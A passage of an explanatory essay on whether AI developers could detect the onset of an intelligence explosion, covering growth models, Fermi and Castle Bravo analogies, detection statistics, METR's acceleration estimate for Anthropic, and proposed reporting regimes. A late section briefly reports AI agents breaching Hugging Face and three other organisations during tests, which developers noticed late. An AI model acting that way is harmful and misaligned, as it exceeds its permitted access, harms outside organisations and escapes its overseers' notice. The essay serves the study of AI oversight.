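Uncertainty about r can shrink as evidence comes in, unlike the randomness of future discoveries. Under Li and colleagues' prior, ten years of full automation without a singularity should lower the probability that r exceeds 1 from 74% to about 18%. Even then, if r did exceed 1, there would be roughly an even chance of waiting at least another ten years. An observer with data on how fast software was improving could learn much more, and sooner.

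Whether the endpoint is easier to predict than the trajectory depends on what we know about r. If we know that r exceeds 1 and will stay there, the singularity is certain in the model, though its date may be uncertain by years. Until we know that, we also have to forecast whether the singularity will happen at all. On the estimates above, its probability is anywhere from about a half to nearly 1, and lower if computing power is a serious bottleneck. Citing the model to show that an explosion is inevitable therefore assumes that r will stay above 1, which is the main point in dispute.

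### What the model leaves out

Li and colleagues say repeatedly that their calculated dates are not forecasts of AI development. The model's months start at full automation, not today. It leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and keeps ε constant forever. A ceiling on software or a fixed delay in the loop would rule out the singularity here too, even with random arrivals.

Every improvement in the model is also permanent and independent of the others. In real research, one discovery often makes several more possible, and some apparent discoveries turn out to be wrong. Li and colleagues give an example from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal AI model, and three were removed a day later because of a sign error. If people have to check a result before anyone can build on it, counting results as they appear will overstate how fast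 usable knowledge is growing.

The basic model also doesn't allow for decisions about what the AI researchers work on. In a separate version without random arrivals, Li and colleagues let a developer move some of its AI workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant half of the workforce would only delay the singularity, from about 17 months to 44. But increasing the share as software improved could prevent it. With an r of 1.386, growth would be only exponential if the developer had moved 47% of the workforce by the time software was ten times better, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times better.

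Preventing the singularity would not necessarily keep people in control. Li and colleagues construct a case in which growth stays exponential and nearly all the AI researchers end up working on oversight, yet oversight keeps falling further behind because new ideas about oversight get harder to find too quickly.

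## Why the developer might not recognise the onset

A plan that depends on the current doubling time is useful only if somebody at the company knows that an explosion has begun. The LessWrong commenter thought that whoever sets one off may not know until afterwards. The developers might not foresee that their project will succeed, might pass the threshold for accelerating progress without noticing, or might notice but badly misjudge how large the effect will be. The usual historical examples involve failures to foresee success or to judge the size of the effect, so they provide little evidence about whether a developer would notice the onset.

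### What Wilbur Wright and Fermi failed to foresee

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is the best-known argument that inventors cannot see their own success coming. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay and quoted his warning that people who fail to act without an alarm will, in the average case, do nothing until "it's essentially over". The LessWrong comment made much the same point seven years later.

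One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years", two years before they achieved powered flight. The quotation comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, part of which appears in the online collection *Great Aviation Quotes*. He was recalling the remark seven years later to explain why he had given up making predictions. His account is still quite believable, because in the summer of 1901 the brothers' new glider had produced far less lift than they had calculated.

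But Wilbur's gloom didn't last until the first flight. That autumn the brothers tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could steer. On 17 December 1903 Orville set up a camera before they tried the engine-powered machine, so they evidently thought it might fly.

Yudkowsky's other main example is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and three years later ran the first one. The figure probably comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, said he meant 10%. Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so this was hardly a gross error. Fermi also changed his mind quickly. Within weeks, he and others had found that a uranium nucleus releases about two neutrons when it splits, and he began working out how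 to use them. Yudkowsky believes Fermi also said in 1940 that useful power from fission was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but admits he didn't keep the citation, so the remark shouldn't count for much.

Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts failed, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. The cases show that developers can be surprised, but not how often. He also gives a good reason to expect surprise. People judge how far off an invention is by how hard it would be with today's tools. When Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, physicists had to split atoms by bombarding them with particles, which was slow and laborious. A chain reaction avoids this work because each split atom provides the particles that split the next.

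One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, even the last, the player correctly expects to need 20 more. But when the 1 comes up, the player sees it at once. Yudkowsky writes that Fermi saw how to build the first reactor three months before he built it, and that the people who still thought it was fifty years away were outside the project. His argument is therefore a stronger warning to governments and rival companies than to the developer.

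The leading AI companies also differ from Wilbur Wright in 1901 because they are openly trying to automate AI research, as Chan and colleagues point out. They would hardly be surprised to succeed, but they might not expect how automation affects the pace of progress.

### The first reactor and the Castle Bravo bomb

By December 1942, Fermi could predict the threshold almost exactly. His team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons. While k is below 1, a chain started by a single neutron dies out after 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), neutrons in all. That makes 10 neutrons if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. The neutron count rises sharply as k approaches 1, but its reciprocal falls steadily to zero, in a line that is easy to extend on a graph.

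Fermi plotted a quantity of this kind as the pile grew, and used it to predict that the pile would become critical at about the 56th layer. His colleagues stopped after the 57th, on the night of 1 December. The next day they pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. At each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had said it would. At the final step it kept climbing, as he had also predicted.

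He could do this because his theory fitted his measurements and he could stop at any layer for as long as he liked. AI developers have neither advantage to the same degree. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, lie on both sides of the threshold. A company that paused at 90% automation to see where its progress settled might have to wait years to find out.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, shows that people can know exactly when an explosion begins and still be wrong about its size. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which greatly increased the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone.

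An assumption in the growth equation could also hide a large effect. Chan and colleagues treat doubling software quality as equivalent to doubling the research workforce. If it were instead equivalent to multiplying the workforce by 2.8, the growth exponent ε would be 1.09 instead of 0.39, and a tenfold speed-up would take under eight months instead of 17.

If the first doubling took 4.5 months in both cases, the developer would see little sign of the difference until the second doubling, which would take 2.1 months instead of 3.4. That pace would leave at least some time to discover the mistake and respond. The designers of Castle Bravo had none, because the bomb released its energy in a tiny fraction of a second.

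### No jump at the threshold

In Fermi's reactor, the number of neutrons levelled off below the threshold and kept growing above it. Software quality, by contrast, keeps growing on both sides, and the speed of progress does not change at the threshold itself. In the growth equation, the growth rate is c·A^ε. If we set A to 1 at full automation, A^ε is also 1 for every value of ε, so the growth rate at that point is c. The value of r only affects whether progress gradually speeds up or slows down afterwards.

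The table shows how slowly the difference appears if the first doubling takes 4.5 months in each case and β is 1.01.

| Doublings completed | Months taken if r is 0.8 | Months taken if r is 1 | Months taken if r is 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 10.6 |

In the last column, the doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. After eight months, the only sign of an explosion is that the second doubling has finished about a month early. If we match the starting speeds instead of the lengths of the first doublings, accelerating progress completes its first doubling only 17 days before steady progress does, and delays of that size are common in research.

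A developer can't rely on a capability test to identify the threshold either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* places it where a small improvement in an AI system's research ability brings enough further progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. This threshold depends on the whole research process and need not match any particular level of intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns against assuming, as some people have, that full automation guarantees self-sustaining acceleration. If r is below 1, a company could replace every human researcher and still see its progress slow down.

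*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep it going without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Developers are not in that situation, because they keep buying chips. Suppose a fully automated company has an r of 0.9, so that its progress would fade on a fixed number of chips. Suppose also that its chips, and with them the number of AI researchers it can run, grow 3.7-fold a year, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI in recent years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, its software will be improving 2.5 times as fast after a year. With an r of 1.39 and no new chips, it would be improving 2.7 times as fast. So the company could see a clear acceleration and still not know which side of the threshold it was on.

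Progress might jump when a company first puts a huge number of AI researchers to work. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is that software would immediately improve eight times as fast. The company would certainly notice the jump, but the jump alone wouldn't show whether an explosion had started. With an r of 0.8, the extra speed would fade, but progress would stay faster than before for over two years. The first doubling would take 17 days whether r was 0.8 or 1.2. The second would take about 20 days with an r of 0.8 and about 15 with an r of 1.2, so the company would have to measure a difference of about five days to tell early whether an explosion had started.

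Researchers' own impressions are not much help in recognising the onset of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky points out that engineers on leading projects always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy. He overstated this a little, since some research staff now delegate all their coding to AI systems and have almost certainly noticed the change. But this tells them only that AI has taken over a task. Nobody can tell by introspection whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, because that depends on the dates and rate of improvements.

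### A test for an ideal observer

Li and colleagues calculate how long an observer would need, under ideal conditions, to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. They use their random-arrival model, in which improvements of a fixed size come at unpredictable intervals. The observer sees exactly when each improvement arrives and must choose between two hypotheses. Either the average wait stays the same, as it does when r is 1, or it has shrunk by a known proportion with each improvement since the start. The observer decides once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance, and the chance of error must be at most 5% whichever hypothesis is true.

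The results depend heavily on the size of the improvements. The table uses an ε of 0.39 and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The time left is the time until the singularity in the model.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to the decision (months) | Pace of progress by then, compared with the start | Average time left (months) | 5% to 95% range for the time left (months) |
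|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 times | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3 times | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| A doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| A tenfold jump | 5 | 24.9 | 89 times | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

If progress consists of many 1% improvements, the observer recognises the explosion with most of it still to come. If it consists of doublings, the observer recognises the explosion only after progress has become more than ten times faster, which is where Chan and colleagues' calculation ends. With tenfold jumps, just over a week is left on average. The commenter's claim is therefore nearly right if AI advances through a few large breakthroughs and the observer has only their timing to go on.

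Noticing an elevenfold speed-up can take this long because an observer who tracks doublings has only nine waits to judge by, and the early ones are almost as long as they would be under steady progress. The later ones are much shorter, but a short wait can also be luck. Even if the average wait stays at 4.5 months, about one wait in ten will be shorter than two weeks. The developer would know that the last few doublings had come quickly, but would struggle to rule out a lucky run.

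With 1% improvements, an observer who accepted a 20% chance of error rather than 5% could decide after about 4.6 months instead of 6.6. For many precautions, 80% confidence would be ample.

### The cube-root law

Early observations say very little about acceleration. After ten 1% improvements, ε = 0.39 makes the next one arrive only about 4% sooner on average, and single waits vary far too much for anyone to see that. How quickly the evidence builds up depends on

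ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h),

where h is the size of an improvement. This is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate, and for 1% improvements it is about 0.0039.

After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate is kℓ higher than at the start. If progress really is accelerating, the next wait adds about (kℓ)²/2 on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of acceleration. Adding this up over n waits gives roughly ℓ²n³/6. For an error of 5% the total has to reach about 5.4, which leads to Li and colleagues' cube-root law for the number of improvements needed:

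n ≈ 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3).

This gives 129 for 1% improvements, where the exact answer is 130. It is less accurate for large improvements. For doublings, it gives between seven and eight, where the exact answer is nine.

Because the evidence grows with the cube of n, most of it arrives late. The first 65 of the 130 improvements provide about an eighth of it. An observer who looks halfway through and finds nothing has therefore learned little.

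At the decision, the share of the expected time still left is approximately e^(−3.19·∛ℓ). Making the improvements ten times smaller only roughly halves the delay. If each were 0.1% instead of 1%, the observer would need about 600 of them, and the decision would come after 3.5 months instead of 6.6.

The same formula applies to explosions that are slow because r is close to 1, which are harder to detect but leave more time. If ε were 0.039 instead of 0.39, with 1% improvements, the observer would need almost three years to recognise the acceleration, but about eleven years would remain. Li and colleagues prove that if r can be arbitrarily close to 1, no fixed number of observations is enough.

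### What a real developer would know

Li and colleagues deliberately made the test easy for the observer, for instance by assuming that the observer knows the initial pace exactly. Someone who had to estimate the pace from the same record would probably need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. With 1% improvements, the decision would then come after about nine months, with seven and a half months left.

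The observer also knows that any acceleration began with the first wait. In a real company, automation spreads gradually, so the onset could come at any point in a long record, and somebody would have to keep checking for it. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The company could demand stronger evidence at each check, but it would then take longer to recognise a real explosion.

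The test also omits other explanations, such as a speed-up that lasts only while the company is adding chips. Even a correct result would not establish the size of the effect, because, as Ord showed, growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity.

Real records are also much less detailed. People see experiments, papers and new models, but often can't tell which contain a lasting improvement. Outsiders have to rely mainly on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that it can be misleading when AI systems master several benchmarks in quick succession, because nobody knows how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another. It estimates the systems' abilities together with the tests' difficulty, and uses simulated data to test how much evidence is needed to detect a sudden doubling of the pace of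 progress. An explosion that followed the growth equation would be harder to spot, because the pace would never change abruptly. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, it takes nine and a half months to double.

But a developer knows much more than dates. It has records of what each improvement was, how much computing power it took to find, and how much of the work AI systems did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their limit doesn't apply to anyone with such information. The developer could try to estimate r directly instead of waiting for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues explain that this requires data on how research spending is split between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Tadepalli argues that better data on the efficiency of the leading models would help the most. Developers could collect most of this data before they reach full automation.

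A company could also experiment on itself, for example by giving some teams more AI researchers but no extra chips and seeing whether they found improvements fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work. This would be the closest equivalent to Fermi's measurements below the threshold. It would be expensive, and the results might not hold for much better systems. But a company that did it well could suspect an explosion months before the timing of its improvements showed any sign of one. A developer who found out only afterwards would probably have been unlucky with a few large breakthroughs or have failed to look for early signs.

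### Smoke without an alarm

Individual researchers may also recognise the signs before the company acts on them. Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

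Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look foolish by panicking, so they try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects the evidence about AI to remain open to dispute until very near the end. He thought sceptics were waiting for signs such as an AI system that seemed smart in conversation. Another commenter later said that ChatGPT seemed smart to them, and asked whether it was therefore already an AGI.

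Developers may not recognise the onset even though they employ people to measure progress. A researcher who reports that the doubling time has fallen from 4.5 months to 3.4 will have colleagues who attribute it to luck or new chips, and some of them will have a launch to protect. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure one.

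Another commenter on the essay thought that people respond to fire alarms largely because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing a more or less arbitrary advance in AI and training people to change their behaviour when it happens. A company could do the same with its doubling time, by deciding beforehand which value will make it stop and investigate. This wouldn't make the evidence any clearer, but staff could act without first having to agree on what it meant.

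## What developers can measure, and how late they have noticed

Anthropic already has a threshold of roughly this kind: whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace at which its models improve. The company did not find such a doubling in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Both findings could be right, because METR did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic was evidently close enough to its threshold that it was hard to tell whether the company had crossed it.

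### A doubling that is hard to pin down

METR published its estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

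METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The estimate depends on which models are compared and when the faster period begins.

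| Comparison | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models, with a break in October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's test of April 2026, with a break at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Anthropic's test of April 2026, with a break at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |

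*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, describes the April test, which Anthropic ran for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, which was only two months older, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Starting the fast period one model later more than doubled the estimate, because it then depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

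Todd gave good reasons for caution in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* One model above the trend barely changes the best estimate of the trend, and Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period. An unusually large training run would also have brought forward gains that were coming anyway. METR's figure in November was close to the lower of the two April estimates. Anthropic therefore had an estimate in April that was about right, but little way to tell that it was more accurate than the other, which was more than twice as large.

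The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

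Applying Anthropic's threshold also requires separating AI's contribution from everything else. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. By that estimate, if the overall pace has doubled, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. The overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to account for a doubling.

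Not everyone reads the threshold this way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Anthropic's own estimate in August was just as close. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR was right, because a threshold at exactly 2 gives a yes or a no even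 when the estimate differs from 2 by far less than the measurement error.

### Activity and progress

Most of the other indicators count work rather than results. On 17 September, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" with only high-level human supervision had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made these ratings.

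If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times faster. METR found that most of the acceleration comes from researchers who use AI as an assistant, and this indicator leaves out their gains.

The share can also rise when nobody is working faster. Suppose a company does 100 projects a month and Claude leads one of them. The company then adds 34 small projects, all led by Claude, because they have become cheap to run. Claude now leads 35 of 134 projects, or 26%, while the staff do the same work as before. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises this objection to any measure of the fraction of work that AI does, because having AI changes what work a company takes on.

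OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It meant a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

By the middle of August, OpenAI's agents were also running for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Li and colleagues point out that this is an operational indicator, not an estimate of effective research labour or of r. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends it finding a better way to train models. OpenAI noted that growth in computing power makes such figures harder to interpret.

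OpenAI's use of chips for agents is somewhat better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the company's statement in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it presumably thought the agents were worth more. We still can't infer from this how much faster its research became.

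Studies of programming suggest that coding activity can grow much more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Downloads aren't the goal of AI research, so the ratio may be different there. But AI companies also have to decide which code is worth writing and whether it works. A writer at Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

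*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* accounts for this loss with "operational closure", the fraction of AI's potential contribution that makes it through development and improves the next system. Agents that proposed twice as many improvements would bring no gain if the share that reached the next model fell by half. This might happen if the people who check the proposals had no time to check more.

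The technology writer Ramez Naam was sceptical of the developers' figures for a similar reason. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's later estimate doesn't refute him, because it mainly covers well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from 17 November in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

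### Researchers' estimates of their own speed

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them may be unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed, so they had overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

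The trial provides little evidence of how useful AI is now, because it used tools from early 2025. METR had newer data on how AI speeds up developers by the time of its *February 2026 progress report*, and technical workers who answered its survey in May estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. The trial is still relevant because it shows how wrong people were about work they had just done.

AI companies have continued to use such estimates. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to similar surveys. The reported gains have grown quickly. In April, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By October,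 users of the company's best internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times in informal polls and interviews, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity wouldn't give the pace of progress, because research also needs chips. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagreed, guessing that making each researcher about five times as fast would be enough. It interpreted the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times.

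METR's findings provide a rough check on these numbers. Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled by the time users of its best model reported a 12-fold gain, and the true gain was probably smaller. Forty-fold therefore looks much too high, even after allowing for the part of the acceleration that AI didn't cause. A company that relied on that figure would expect a doubling to be far off when it had nearly arrived.

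### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Even if AI had caused all of the acceleration at Anthropic, the acceleration might stop as soon as the company stopped adding chips and staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, roughly calculates whether the feedback is strong enough to continue without those additions.

The calculation uses points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On past data, tripling AI software's efficiency raises the index by about 7 points, so each point takes roughly 15% more efficiency. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, and therefore that 15% more efficiency takes 15% more effort. The loop can then sustain an acceleration only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15%.

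The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has added about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and his co-authors think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though they think it is getting stronger.

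The threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. The tripling comes from a 2024 estimate, but the paper also lists a newer one, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster than the paper assumes, given how much computing power OpenAI now devotes to coding agents, and this would raise the threshold again. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore much weaker evidence against a self-sustaining loop than it appears.

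The 12-fold gain reported in October doesn't settle the matter either. A rise in productivity from six times to 12 times would meet the 15% threshold only if the two models were less than about 5 points apart. Even then, total research effort, which also depends on chips, would have to have risen as much as researchers' productivity.

An acceleration can also sustain itself for a while and then stop. AI might be very good at improving the low-level code that tells chips what to do, but if that code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, it can only become twice as efficient. After that, progress would depend on parts of the research that AI had not sped up. The paper calls this a growth spurt, and a company in the middle of one might easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

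Companies could make the opposite mistake if each looks only at its own data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that an industry can cross the threshold even if no company in it does. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival, which hires its staff and reads its papers. On its own, each company's loop would fade, because 0.7 is less than 1. Together they produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one, so progress builds on itself. Both companies could correctly report that their own feedback was too weak for an explosion without seeing that the industry had started one.

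### When people found out

Outsiders have already been slow to recognise one large acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. The data include a model released in November 2025, so Epoch published this result more than a year and a half after the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI doing AI research doesn't seem to have been the cause. An acceleration may therefore take a long time to confirm, and detecting it doesn't show what caused it.

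The recent acceleration at Anthropic also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast.

In a second document published on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had considered the matter in August, so this was a disagreement about evidence rather than an oversight. But an early warning loses much of its value if experts are still debating four months later whether the threshold was crossed.

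Developers have also been late to notice what their own systems were doing. The AI company Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that somebody had attacked it between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. In August, OpenAI learned of another intrusion that had happened in June. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April, though it may have known about the breaches for some time before disclosing them.

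In these cases, developers were slow to notice what their agents had done, but none of them missed an intelligence explosion. A company can overlook some of its agents' actions and still have good records of how fast its models are improving. The cases are still evidence against the idea that developers automatically know what is happening on their own computers, especially as agents become more numerous. Delays of about a week to two months would matter little early in an explosion like the one Chan and colleagues calculate, when software takes months to double. But the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and by then a two-month delay would be far too long.

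### What outsiders can see

People outside the companies would probably learn of an explosion even later. Developers use new systems internally first, so the public sees an improved model only after it has been helping with research for some time. METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models, which had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that on public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. With the recent internal models included, the estimate rose from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

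Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the developers. Sarma and colleagues agree that outsiders inferring the level of automation from indirect signs would get far less reliable results. They want companies to monitor automation in a standard way, but expect each to hesitate to publish figures that might help competitors or attract regulators.

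Anthropic invited METR in and gave it extensive access, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

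That is a reasonable argument for keeping a recipe secret, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Full access didn't remove the uncertainty, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report to governments and independent auditors, who could see sensitive figures without publishing them. They note that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify what to report. Their proposed indicators fall into three groups.

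| Purpose | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an explosion is likely | How far chips, data, long training runs and tasks that resist automation hold research back; how spending divides between people, experiments and AI researchers |
| Detecting the onset | The fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce; how fast algorithms become more efficient |
| Checking that people remain in control | How the company decides to expand internal use of AI; where AI takes part in important research decisions and who oversees it; incidents involving internal systems |

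The indicators of onset are much more informative together than separately. AI's share of contributions could rise because a company changed the kind of work it does, and efficiency gains could speed up because of more chips or a good idea. An explosion would become a serious possibility if both kept rising while the company's spending on other inputs grew no faster than before.

Nobody has published some of the most useful figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no data on what share of their research budgets companies spend on running AI systems to do research. It also suggests a simple way to learn whether chips are holding research back: ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be guesses, and METR's trial is a reason not to trust them too much, but asking every few months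 could at least show whether the chip shortage was getting worse.

Reporting also has to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if the most important advances come in the late 2020s. They want governments to decide in advance which results should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Chan and colleagues go further and consider placing independent staff inside some companies, just as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants.
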